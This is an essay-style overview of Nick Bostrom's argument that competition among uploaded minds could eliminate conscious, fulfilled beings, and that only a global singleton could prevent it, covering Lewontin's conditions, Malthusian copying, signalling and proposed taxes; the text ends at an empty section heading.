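# Dystopian future evolution and the case for global coordination to prevent it

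## The argument in outline and the ideas it uses

Dystopian evolution, in the philosophy of the long-term future, is the possibility that competition keeps producing more complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating every kind of being that people have reason to care about. The economy could keep growing and technology could keep improving with nobody left to enjoy the results. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gave the worry its standard form. The philosopher described one future in which minds hand over their functions to specialised modules until no conscious mind remains, and another in which minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. He argued that if evolution is heading towards a future like these, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent it.

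A great deal hangs on that "if". The argument runs in two steps:

- If the fitness landscape of the future makes a dystopian course the default, then humanity can avoid long-term disaster only by taking control of its own evolution.
- Only a singleton could take that control. A singleton is a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, which need not be a world government.

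Fitness here means how fast a type of agent or organisation multiplies relative to others in its environment, and the fitness landscape is the pattern of which traits are fit. The reason for the second step, very roughly, is that any country that tried to restrain competition alone would lose ground to rivals that did not.

Bostrom never asserts the "if". He writes that there is no strong reason for or against it, disclaims any prediction, and describes his aim as undermining confidence that evolution will turn out well. Showing that the bad course is somewhat unlikely therefore doesn't refute his argument, though showing that it is extremely unlikely would make the argument practically irrelevant. To refute it, a critic would have to show that a bad default could be escaped without controlling evolution, or that several independent powers could jointly control evolution.

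This agnosticism is compatible with worry. Two years earlier, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) had listed the same scenario among those with "significant probability" and called it a weighty concern for long-term strategy. Even if the argument is sound, it does not amount to advice to start building a singleton. Bostrom treats present policy as a separate question, because a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

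### The Panglossian view

Bostrom argues against an attitude he names after Dr Pangloss, the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On the Panglossian view, the past gives good grounds for expecting evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, to continue in desirable directions. Life on Earth began with unconscious replicators and went on to produce minds, language and reason. Culture and technology then sped up development, and the last few hundred years brought longer lives and far more productive work.

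Bostrom gives two reasons why past progress may not continue. It may have been luck, and even a trend that has been reliable so far can stop.

An obvious reply to the objection from luck is that billions of years of success do not look like luck. Bostrom answers that this evidence is subject to an observation selection effect, meaning that we can only see cases in which someone exists to observe them. He asks the reader to suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life emerges, it dies out before producing anyone who could ponder their origins. We would still expect to see the long run of success that we do see.

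On an optimistic hypothesis, life nearly always goes on to produce observers; on a pessimistic one, it does so on one planet in a thousand. If an outside inspector picks a planet with life at random and finds observers there, that result is about a thousand times more likely under the optimistic hypothesis, so an inspector who started out undecided should now be roughly 99.9% confident in it. The planet's own inhabitants, however, could never have found themselves on a planet where life failed to produce observers. Under either hypothesis, creatures who look back over their planet's history will see an unbroken line from microbes to themselves. Because that evidence has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, an undecided inhabitant should stay undecided.

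This reasoning works only if there are many planets with life, as Bostrom notes in the 2002 paper. If there are ten thousand, and observers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of evolving on each, it is practically certain (about 99.995%) that they evolve somewhere. If there were only one in the cosmos, the pessimistic hypothesis would give us a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, and our existence would be real evidence for the optimistic view.

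Anyone who thinks that being an observer is itself a reason to give more credence to hypotheses with more observers will still reject this reasoning and agree with the inspector. Bostrom conceded in 2002 that the methodology was very complex and needed more foundational work. He also allows that a close study of the evolutionary record might get around the filter by showing which steps were hard and which were almost inevitable, but he does not attempt that study in either paper.

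The selection effect also explains only part of the record. People were already pondering their origins in ancient Athens, so observers could exist without the gains in health and knowledge of the last few centuries. Bostrom needs his other objection to answer that part of the optimist's evidence. Even if the rise of intelligent life was almost inevitable, it happened because certain traits, perhaps including consciousness and playfulness, helped our ancestors to reproduce in the conditions they lived in. If technology changes those conditions, the same process could start to favour other traits. Most of the 2004 paper develops this second objection, so a reader who distrusts all reasoning about observers can drop the 99.9% example and lose little of the argument.

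### What natural selection requires

Talk of evolution among ideas, companies or computer programs can sound like a loose metaphor. Whether it is one depends on what natural selection needs in order to operate, and the biologist Richard Lewontin gave an answer that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called perhaps the most commonly cited. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, Darwin's scheme has three parts:

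- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- **Differential reproduction.** Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Inheritance.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin points out that the scheme specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so a population would evolve just as well if children resembled their parents through culture rather than genes. Anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits may evolve, whether or not it is an organism.

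Software fits the scheme better than most animals do. Programs differ, people copy some of them much more than others, and a copy can be identical to its original. Ideas fit less well because a learner may garble what a teacher says, but a belief that leads its holders to recruit others will tend to become more common. Firms are harder to fit because they have no obvious offspring, but a firm does pass something on when it opens branches run on its own methods or when rivals imitate it. Bostrom relies on this breadth, using "reproductive success" to cover sexual reproduction, the duplication of software minds and the spread of forms of organisation.

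Selection at these levels may be weak even where the scheme applies. Lewontin himself complained in 1970 that biologists had accepted selection on units other than the individual with almost no direct verification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry treats the spread of "memes", units of culture that people copy from one another, as a case that a precise statement of the conditions for natural selection would have to include or exclude.

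Scarcity is also missing from the list, although people often describe evolution as a fight over too little food. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria with different division times, growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and they start in equal numbers, then after five hours the fast strain has doubled fifteen times and the slow strain ten times. The fast strain now outnumbers the slow one by 32 to 1 and makes up 97% of the population, even though the slow strain has grown about a thousandfold. A type can therefore shrink to almost nothing as a share of the world while prospering in absolute terms. Whether that should count as a disaster comes up later.

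Lewontin also reports an experiment that shows how much fitness depends on the environment. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues grew RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, and a resistant mutant took 2.0. If the two types started in equal numbers and grew unchecked for 41 minutes, the mutants would outnumber the ordinary RNA by more than a thousand to one. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, and the mutant had no advantage. The experimenters had changed the *fitness function*, the rule by which an environment determines which traits are fit. In human societies, the environment includes laws and institutions. Bostrom proposes changing the fitness function on purpose, for instance through taxes and subsidies, so that the ways of life worth preserving are also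 the ones that spread.

A population can satisfy all three of Lewontin's conditions without any type taking over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases in which each type spreads when it is the rarer one, and the population settles into a stable mixture. The dystopian scenarios therefore also require that *fitness-maximisers*, agents that devote all their resources to growth and reproduction, keep their advantage however common they become. Bostrom builds this into the cases he describes, where the fitness-maximisers prevail "by assumption". That is legitimate in a conditional argument, but it leaves open how often the assumption would hold in the real world.

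### Uploading

Biological selection on humans is slow, because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. Bostrom's scenarios move quickly because he supposes that people will one day be able to *upload*, or copy a human mind into software. (Other writers call the result an emulation, or "em".) In the procedure he describes, technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software then reconstructs a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the strength of their connections, and a powerful computer runs a model of the whole network. By the 2002 paper's definition, a successful upload keeps the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. A copy arrives fully grown, so a population of uploads could double in days or less. Bostrom writes in *The Future of Humanity* that an upload on fast enough hardware might live through a year of experience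 in an hour. Unless something limited copying, he expects a *Malthusian condition* to follow quickly, in which population grows until average income falls to subsistence. Uploads would meet Lewontin's conditions almost perfectly, since they would differ as people differ and could pass on everything they are. Artificial intelligences could copy themselves just as fast, so the speed of the process does not depend on uploading alone.

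### Bangs and whimpers

Bostrom classes the dystopian scenarios as existential risks. An existential risk, as Bostrom defined it in 2002, is one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half of the definition is what lets in a future full of activity. He sorted these risks into four kinds, borrowing two of the names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

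| Kind | What happens | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nuclear war |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never develop into something greater | A stifling world government halts progress |
| Shriek | A technologically enhanced civilisation arises, but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable | One upload takes over |
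| Whimper | Such a civilisation arises, then drifts irrevocably away from what we value | Evolution erodes our core values |

Under this definition, a future also counts as a whimper if the things we value survive, but only to a minuscule degree compared with what was possible. The 2004 paper sets aside futures in which evolution leads back to simpler forms, so complexity keeps rising in every scenario it discusses.

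Whimpers are slow, but Bostrom argued in 2002 that they may depend on early choices and so should not simply be left to later generations, since an evolutionary process or a race to colonise space could be difficult or impossible to halt once it has begun. His classification also includes a repressive global regime, which he counts as a shriek, so setting up a singleton to avoid a whimper carries some risk of causing a shriek.

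### The paper and the people who took it up

A draft of Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* circulated in May 2001. The 2002 paper cited it as a companion piece and summarised it in an eleven-step appendix, which Bostrom called a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof. He finished the essay only in 2004, and it was published that year as a chapter in *Death and Anti-Death*, a collection edited by Charles Tandy. A mailing-list reply, *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (Wilson, 2004), quotes him as saying that the essay had been lying around half-written since 2001. Bostrom kept revising it after publication, and the version on his website cites work from as late as 2009.

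The economist Robin Hanson argues for accepting competition and the changed descendants it brings. He commented on the paper, which cites his earlier essays on uploads and space colonisation. Carl Shulman has examined how related uploads might form *superorganisms*, groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Guive Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The economist Bryan Caplan fears world government more than the dangers it is meant to prevent, because if it turned totalitarian it would have no rivals to bring it down.

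## How competition could eliminate everything of value

Bostrom's conditional argument matters only if a growing and increasingly intelligent economy could plausibly end up with nothing of value in it. He describes two ways this could happen. In both, people make choices that give them an advantage, and those who choose differently lose ground, without anyone setting out to destroy anything.

### The Mindless Outsourcers

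The first scenario begins with a few people who upload their minds and make many copies. Meanwhile, neuroscience and AI research advance until engineers can isolate *modules* of a mind, such as the parts that do arithmetic or put thoughts into words, and connect them to modules from other uploaded minds.

Modules from different minds may need training before they can communicate. In Bostrom's scenario, modules that conform to a common standard cooperate more easily and so produce more, which puts pressure on the rest to conform. Several standards might coexist, with some modules specialising in translating between them.

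Once such a market exists, an upload that needs arithmetic only when it does its accounts can stop maintaining the ability and rent it by the hour. It can hire a language module to express its thoughts. It can also hand its personal decisions to a certified "executive-module", which would scan its goals and manage its assets to suit them. Bostrom uses *outsourcing* to mean replacing parts of one's mind with specialised modules bought from others.

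Some uploads would rather keep their faculties than outsource them. Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. A hobby gardener can be inefficient because she doesn't garden for a living. An upload that pays for its hardware out of its earnings has less room for inefficiency, since rivals who outsource can do the same work for less, spend the savings on more copies of themselves, and outcompete it over time.

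If consciousness depends on many abilities working together in one mind, this process eventually leaves nobody conscious, perhaps without any single purchase appearing to end consciousness.

Such an economy might contain lone modules, vast colonies of modules, and things about as complex as a human mind but very different in structure. To judge whether a world full of them would be worth having, Bostrom looks at how we treat comparable things today. Companies and nation states are more complex than the people in them, yet most of us value them only for what they do for people, and we close a useless company without worrying that it will suffer. Among simpler things, nobody thinks it wrong to erase a piece of computer code, and a surgeon who removes an epileptic centre from a brain harms no one if the rest of the brain works better without it. Bostrom thinks most of us would care about alien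 minds of roughly human complexity only if they could have conscious experiences.

A society could therefore be full of structures far more intelligent than anything that exists now and still contain nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom calls this, in a sense, an "uninhabited society". He objects to it because these machines would have no welfare that matters, not because they would have replaced biological humans. He sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon.

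A society with no people in it might still show all the usual signs of economic growth. *Ascended Economy?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes algorithm-run banks that lend to algorithm-run companies, which make goods for other algorithm-run companies. Together they dig mines, lay railways and build factories that make robots to work in more factories.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala (2012) uses another of Sol Spiegelman's experiments with viral RNA to explain why a mind might lose whatever it no longer needs. Spiegelman repeatedly moved the RNA to fresh dishes that held everything it needed to make copies. The RNA no longer needed the genes that build a virus's protein coat, and shorter strands copied faster, so it shrank from 4,500 bases to a few hundred. Sotala thinks many human traits have lasted because our bodies and surroundings made them useful,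 and that technology will loosen those constraints one after another.

The comparison is imperfect because the RNA became simpler, whereas complexity keeps rising in Bostrom's scenarios. But an economy can grow more complex as a whole while each of its parts loses abilities, which is roughly what happens to the outsourcers.

### How big is an efficient mind?

The scenario would fail if whole minds were more efficient than separate modules, and Bostrom concedes that they might be. Perhaps a mathematics module works well only with a language module fitted to it, and both work well only with a matching executive module. Standardising modules might then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind.

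Economists have long studied a similar problem about companies. In a footnote, Bostrom points to the literature on contracts and transaction costs as background for judging the scenario. He names the economist Ronald Coase's "The Nature of the Firm" (1937) as the classic text, but doesn't work out how it applies. Coase asked why companies employ people when they could buy each task from an outside contractor. He answered that using the market has its own costs, because someone has to find a supplier, agree on a price and write a contract. A firm keeps a task in-house when that is cheaper than buying it, and stops growing when the next task would cost as much to organise inside as to buy.

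The same reasoning can apply to a mind. Suppose an upload takes ten hours to do its accounts, and an outside module will do them for the price of one hour's work. If explaining the accounts and checking the result takes two hours, the upload saves seven hours by outsourcing. If it takes twelve, because the relevant knowledge is scattered through the upload's memory, the upload should keep doing them itself. Much human judgement is probably like the second case. Someone deciding whether to move house or forgive a friend draws on years of memories that would take a long time to explain to someone else.

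Technology would change this, however. Bostrom expects uploads to be able to copy modules at will, send high-bandwidth signals between parts of different minds, and adopt designs that biological neurons could never implement. Human-sized minds may be best only for creatures with human brains. He sees no compelling reason to be confident that any niche would remain for minds like ours.

By Coase's reasoning, the most efficient mind could be much smaller than a human one or much larger, because easier communication makes it easier both to buy from outside and to coordinate a larger whole. It would be something of a coincidence if the best size were the human one, and even then a bundle of that size might not resemble a human mind in design.

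Competition could also produce a world without conscious minds even if no market in modules developed. Bostrom (2014) suggests in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, that uploads might gradually modify themselves until little of the human original remained, or that engineers might design more efficient minds from scratch.

### All-Work-And-No-Fun

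In the second scenario, consciousness survives but most of what makes it worth having is lost. Bostrom lists things people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, philosophy, friendship, parenting and sport. In an economy of uploads, the fittest way of life might instead be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

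An upload that spends a tenth of its running time on music does about 10% less work on the same hardware than an otherwise identical upload with no interest in music. It therefore has fewer resources for copying itself, and the next round of copies will include fewer music-lovers.

This assumes that the music doesn't make the work more productive. Play presumably evolved because it was useful, as Bostrom noted in 2002, and if an hour of music makes the other nine hours more productive, the music-lovers will win, but his point is that nothing guarantees such a benefit.

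Employers could bring about the same result much faster by choosing whom to copy. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of uploads, Robin Hanson bases many of his predictions on how humans behave now, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If Caplan is right, the range of human character could narrow in a single round of hiring, before any new trait had time to evolve.

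Such workers would not necessarily be miserable. In 2014 Bostrom warned against judging this by imagining how we would feel in their place, because the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery could adjust an upload's mood. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood made their workers most productive. Bostrom doesn't predict which mood that would be. It might be joyful eagerness, and the workers might do their jobs in virtual mountaintop palaces, which would take few resources to simulate. It might also be a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. He imagines a runner on a steep treadmill whose next break, which will also be her death, is more than 49 years away.

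### Why present comfort may be temporary

Many people now have far more comfort and leisure than their ancestors had, even though life has always involved competition. Bostrom argues that this comfort depends on two unusual conditions, neither of which is guaranteed to last, so it is weaker evidence against both scenarios than it first appears.

People do not try very hard to reproduce. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him, but hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even where welfare programmes would keep any number of extra children alive. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough to produce large families, but contraception has weakened the link between these desires and reproduction. Bostrom says human nature is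 in an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning our inherited dispositions do not maximise reproduction in our current environment.

If technology and society somehow stayed frozen as they are, he would expect the gap to close. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Culture could get there sooner, and Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and, according to a study from 1953, averaged nine children per woman. (How strongly selection acts on people today is an empirical matter that this argument leaves open.)

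In *If Uploads Come First*, the essay Bostrom cites on the economics of uploading, Hanson (1994) had already called the conflict between modern values and maximal growth a temporary aberration. He considered the reply that ideas can spread between any two people and so might keep families small forever. He doubted they would, because people may differ in how readily they adopt ideas from outside the family. If genes or upbringing can affect that readiness, selection can act on it too.

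The other condition is that humans reproduce slowly even when they want children, since a couple can have only about one a year. Average income rises only if the economy grows faster than the population, and for a long time it has. Thomas Malthus, the political economist after whom the Malthusian condition is named, argued that higher wages would lead workers to raise more surviving children, whose labour would bring wages down again unless something checked population growth. Bostrom thinks the last two hundred years, which seem to have refuted Malthus, show only what happens while people want few children and can't have them quickly.

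### What copying would do to incomes

Uploading immediately removes the second condition and makes the first much less secure, because a few uploads who like copying themselves could soon outnumber everyone else.

If a single upload copied itself and the population doubled every day, after 266 days there would be more uploads than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. In that time, a ship travelling at the speed of light would have gone less than a fifth of the way to the nearest star beyond the Sun.

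Expanding into space would not help later on either. If settlers spread out in all directions at the speed of light, the volume they controlled would grow with the cube of the time elapsed. Doubling their travel time would give them eight times the volume, but the population, doubling daily, would grow eightfold every three days. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any polynomial growth, a comparison Bostrom also makes in a footnote.

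Nobody could build that many uploads, so something has to stop the growth. According to Bostrom, either society limits reproduction or a shortage of resources drives average income down until frequent copying becomes impossible. Income could fall very fast, even if the economy doubled every month, which is far faster than any economy in history has grown. If the population doubled every day, then after ten days there would be 1,024 times as many people and only about 26% more output, so average income would be about one eight-hundredth of what it was. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would soon be bankrupt.

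The wages of uploads could collapse even if most of them had no wish to multiply. Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who has uploaded herself. She doesn't care whether more people like her exist, but she will agree to be copied if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and she thinks $5,000 would cover a copy's hardware and a tolerable life. The copy can borrow to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Each new copy competes for the same work and lowers the wage a little, but she has reason to keep making copies until the wage approaches $5,000.

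One such lawyer may be enough, if nobody forcibly prevents her. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers had risen, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of her. Hanson adds that this would take time, and that a group of near-identical minds might do badly in trades that depend on creativity. He also expects total wealth to rise, which is one reason he is much more optimistic about this than Bostrom. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies a similar argument about scarce inputs to human workers who compete with artificial ones.

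Low wages would not make everyone poor, though, because some people live on what they own. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, argues that biological humans could do quite well if they held investments, avoided having too much of their property stolen, and did not multiply too fast themselves. One participant in the discussion proposed making each family of copies responsible for its own members. A family would have a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income however many copies it contained, so reckless copying would impoverish only the family that did it.

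Another participant answered that unless the prolific families were rare, most people would belong to them, so the typical person would still be poor. The frugal families would also have to defend their wealth indefinitely against families that spent more of theirs on competing. The proposer had assumed an authority strong enough to keep the peace between families, which the critic pointed out would be a singleton.

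I think the proposal weakens the claim that free copying must impoverish everyone, because a rich minority could last as long as its property was secure. It does much less to weaken the claim that most minds would live near subsistence.

### How fast a small advantage takes over

Where most minds live near subsistence, even a small difference in efficiency can decide which of them can afford to make another copy. Under repeated selection, such small differences can have large effects.

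Suppose a type of agent leaves 1% more descendants per generation than everyone else, and starts as one individual in a million. The convenient quantity to follow is its odds, meaning the number of agents of that type divided by the number of all the others. The odds begin at about one to a million and multiply by 1.01 each generation. The type makes up half the population when the odds reach 1, which happens after *n* generations, where

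1.01<sup>*n*</sup> = 1,000,000, so *n* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390.

At 25 years per generation, that is about 35,000 years. At one day per generation, it is less than four years.

| Share of the population | Generations | At 25 years each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 927 | 23,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 1,390 | 35,000 years | 3.8 years |
| 99% | 1,850 | 46,000 years | 5.1 years |

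For the first two-thirds of the time it takes to reach half the population, the new type makes up less than 1% and would be easy to overlook. If generations last one day, a society that noticed the change at 1% would have about fifteen months before the new type became the majority. If the advantage were instead 10% per generation, the new type would reach half the population after 145 generations, or less than five months.

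The calculation ignores luck, which can easily wipe out a type while it has only a few members. It also assumes that the advantage stays at 1% however common the type becomes. The one-day generation is the most doubtful figure. An upload might take seconds to copy, but once uploads have filled the available hardware, a new copy can run only when an old one gives up its hardware. If uploads typically kept their hardware for a year, the same 1,390 generations would take about 1,390 years. The pace would then depend mostly on how quickly less efficient uploads went out of business rather than on how quickly uploads could be copied.

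Uploads may not need to wait for selection to change them. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that minds able to predict which traits will win could modify themselves immediately. For example, an upload that expected its love of music to make it lose its hardware in ten years could delete that love now.

### Could play and art survive as signals?

Animals have lived under severe competition for hundreds of millions of years without becoming uniformly drab. The usual explanation is *costly signalling*, in which an animal advertises a hidden quality through a display that an inferior rival could not sustain. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit peacock can carry, so peahens that choose partners by their tails tend to get healthy ones. People may dance, tell jokes, write poetry and throw expensive parties partly because these things can advertise intelligence, wealth or good allies. If that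 is right, selection might preserve art, play and perhaps even conscious minds because they are extravagant.

Bostrom finds this possibility hard to rule out, but he gives three reasons not to rely on it.

- Many of the displays found in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mating.
- Advanced minds may have cheaper ways to prove what they are like. A bank that is deciding on a loan already cares more about statements and ownership certificates than about the applicant's Rolex. In future an auditing firm might inspect a mind directly and certify that it has the qualities it claims.
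- Many costly signals are worth nothing in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth. Gang violence and the pursuit of fashion may be signals too.

The point about mating does not cover the displays people put on for allies, employers and rivals. Uploads might need to prove themselves to one another even more than people do. Hanson suggested in 1994 that an upload could consciously control its face, which would remove one way people now detect lies.

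Auditing is the more serious threat to the hopeful view because it would meet that need with a fraction of the resources. But it works only if both sides trust the auditor and the client is willing to have its mind inspected, so display might survive where either condition fails. Even then, the surviving displays might be ones nobody would miss, as the potlatch shows.

Happiness may be as vulnerable as art. In 2014 Bostrom considered whether cheerfulness evolved partly to show other people that one was healthy, well liked and confident about the future. If so, humans would be more cheerful than their work requires, and the extra cheerfulness might last only as long as it impressed others.

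### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic agents* for agents that remain conscious and interested in activities worth doing for their own sake. In both scenarios, more efficient types outcompete them. Bostrom points out that the eudaemonic agents could either gradually lose their resources to these rivals and become extinct, or survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. In Lewontin's example of two bacteria, the slower strain lost only in this relative sense.

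Bostrom argued in 2002 that if someone could enforce property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists would lose only in relative terms. Enforcement would have to work over cosmic distances, which he thought would be hard. Without it, he feared that the hobbyists would die out, as less efficient competitors for the same niche usually do.

Extinction would clearly be a disaster. The other case needs more argument, because the eudaemonic agents still have everything they started with. Bostrom argues that the loss of opportunity would be enormous. He compares the fitness-maximisers to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter which the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have put to more meaningful use. Suppose the eudaemonic agents keep the solar system for ever, and the fitness-maximisers take the rest of the galaxy, with its hundred billion or more stars. If the eudaemonic agents would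 otherwise have settled those stars, nearly all the good that could have happened in the galaxy would be lost.

In 2002 Bostrom was more cautious, and wrote that a merely relative defeat might or might not count as a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. He also does not think a falling share is bad in itself. In the 2004 paper he accepts that robots with no feelings could own property and still do more good than harm, if they enlarged the economy enough to leave eudaemonic agents with more resources in total. He cares about how much less the eudaemonic agents have than they could have had.

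Someone could accept this forecast and still deny that a shrinking share is a disaster. On some moral views, an act is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist have lost nothing. Bostrom's verdict also depends on what the winners are like. His comparison with a fire seems fair if they are mindless outsourcers, because nobody would be there to enjoy the rest of the galaxy. But if they are conscious workers who love their work, the galaxy would contain a great deal of satisfaction, though very little art or friendship, and it is much less obvious that those stars would be wasted.

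## Why Bostrom holds that only a global authority could prevent it

Suppose it would be a disaster if eudaemonic agents died out, or if they kept one small corner of the galaxy while fitness-maximisers took the rest. It doesn't follow that anyone could prevent it, or that preventing it would take a singleton. Bostrom reaches that conclusion through a chain of claims. He doesn't number them in the 2004 paper, but they come to something like this:

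1. Left alone, competition will eliminate eudaemonic agents or leave them with a tiny fraction of what they could have had.
2. There are only two ways to prevent this. Either no fitness-maximisers arise, or society changes the fitness function so that eudaemonic traits are the ones that spread.
3. Nobody can reliably keep fitness-maximisers from arising.
4. A free market will not protect eudaemonic agents by itself.
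5. A power that changes the fitness function only within its own borders will lose out to powers that don't.
6. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could change the fitness function and keep it changed.
7. Therefore, if the first claim is true, only a singleton could prevent the disaster.

In the 2002 outline, Bostrom wrote more tentatively that this "may be" the only way. By 2004 he had dropped the "may", and his conclusion depended only on the first claim.

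Bostrom assumes that first claim for the sake of argument, but he answers two reasons why someone who accepts it might still do nothing. The first is that the fitter agents deserve to inherit the world. Bostrom responds with the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good result. The second reason is that evolutionary theory makes the outcome inevitable. Bostrom replies that the theory only predicts which types will spread under a given fitness function, and people can change the function.

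### Are there only two ways out?

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection provide a check on the second claim. Keeping fitness-maximisers from arising would remove the variation that selection needs, and changing the fitness function would alter which types reproduce fastest. The remaining condition is inheritance. If most children of fitness-maximisers grew up to want other things, fitness-maximisers would not take over, however fast they reproduced.

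In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) gives the example of Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculate that if they start at 2% of the population and average eight children while everyone else averages two, they will make up half the population within three generations. But they admit that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, only 1.6 of a couple's eight children would stay, so without converts the movement would shrink by a fifth each generation.

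Uploads would close most of this gap, because a copy starts with all the convictions of the original, though it could change its mind later. Bostrom's argument that it would be hard to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising depends on minds being hard to keep fixed. If that is true of music-lovers, it is presumably true of workaholics too. So conversion is a third way out, at least in principle, but a great many workaholics would have to convert to offset a large difference in growth.

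### Keeping fitness-maximisers from arising

An advanced society could probably stop random changes. An upload is a file, and computers already check files for damage by comparing a short fingerprint calculated from the original with one calculated from the copy. If the fingerprint is 256 bits long, a random error has about a one in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of leaving it unchanged. Bostrom suggests that uploads could verify each copy several times before running it. Designers of self-copying machines could encrypt the instructions, so that almost any random change would turn them into nonsense and the mutant would break down. Biological parents could screen embryos for mutations and avoid the reshuffling of genes by cloning.

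However, accurate copying protects a mind only until it starts running. After that it learns, and it may buy modules from other minds or add abilities no mind has had before. Bostrom points out that such new combinations can have effects nobody predicted. A child with no sign of a fitness-maximising character can become an adult who has one, through ordinary development or exposure to a new idea. An upload might install only modules that pass every test and still find a year later that it no longer cares about music.

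To rule this out, a society might have to ban personal experimentation and enhancement, along with any reorganisation of itself. Bostrom calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself. By his own classification, it might even be a type of existential disaster he calls a crunch. In 2002 his example of a crunch was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and he cites the novel again in 2004 when he rejects the fossilised society.

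Even a perfect ban on new fitness-maximisers would come too late. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and happily give up leisure or outsource their abilities if it helped them to multiply. Accurate copying would help these people by preserving their ambitions as reliably as it preserved anyone else's love of music. They would also have to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about.

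Bostrom therefore keeps prevention only as a supplement, for cases where the harm is clear and the measure is cheap and ethically acceptable. One example would be a law against building powerful artificial intelligences with goals hostile to human values. This part of the argument is convincing because it assumes little. If fitness-maximisers have an advantage even when they are rare, a single failure of prevention anywhere is enough to start the process.

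### Changing the fitness function

Societies already influence who does well in them. A law that punishes theft, for example, leaves burglars worse off and shopkeepers better off. Bostrom says it would be misleading to describe his proposal as help for the weak and unfit, because how a society is organized partly determines which types are weak.

Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds to banning outsourcing outright. Outsourcing is by assumption the most efficient way to do many jobs, so a ban would give up large savings. A tax would let outsourcing continue where it saves the most work. In the earlier example, an upload saved seven hours of work by outsourcing its accounts. If the government imposed a tax worth three hours' work on each such purchase, the upload would still outsource its accounts, but it would do for itself any task where outsourcing saved only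 two hours.

A tax and a subsidy could stop one type of upload from displacing another. Suppose an upload that spends a tenth of its time on music earns 90 a year, and a fitness-maximiser on the same hardware earns 100. Both spend all they have on copying themselves. If the two types are equally common, the government can take 5 from each fitness-maximiser and give it to a music-lover, so that both have 95 and multiply at the same rate. If nine uploads in ten are music-lovers, each fitness-maximiser has to pay 9, because there are fewer of them to pay and more music-lovers to support.

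Bostrom is concerned only with agents that would reduce the total space available to eudaemonic types, so the government would not need to tax every agent that lacks a eudaemonic life. Humans benefit from many other species that pose no serious threat to them, and Bostrom expects eudaemonic agents to benefit in the same way from non-eudaemonic ones that do useful work. Favouring eudaemonic agents in every niche would amount to eliminating all the others.

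Bostrom says little about how the tax office would tell the two kinds of mind apart. A subsidy for eudaemonic minds would also reward agents that only seem to have one. An agent could spend just enough on music or friendship to pass the test, collect the subsidy, and use the rest of its resources to copy itself, so selection would favour skill at passing the test. The auditing firms Bostrom imagines might catch such an agent, but to check for consciousness they would need to know what makes a mind conscious. If their criterion were wrong, the society would select for the wrong minds. Changing the fitness function therefore takes knowledge as well as power, and Bostrom's argument for a singleton is mostly about power.

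### Why a free market would not be enough

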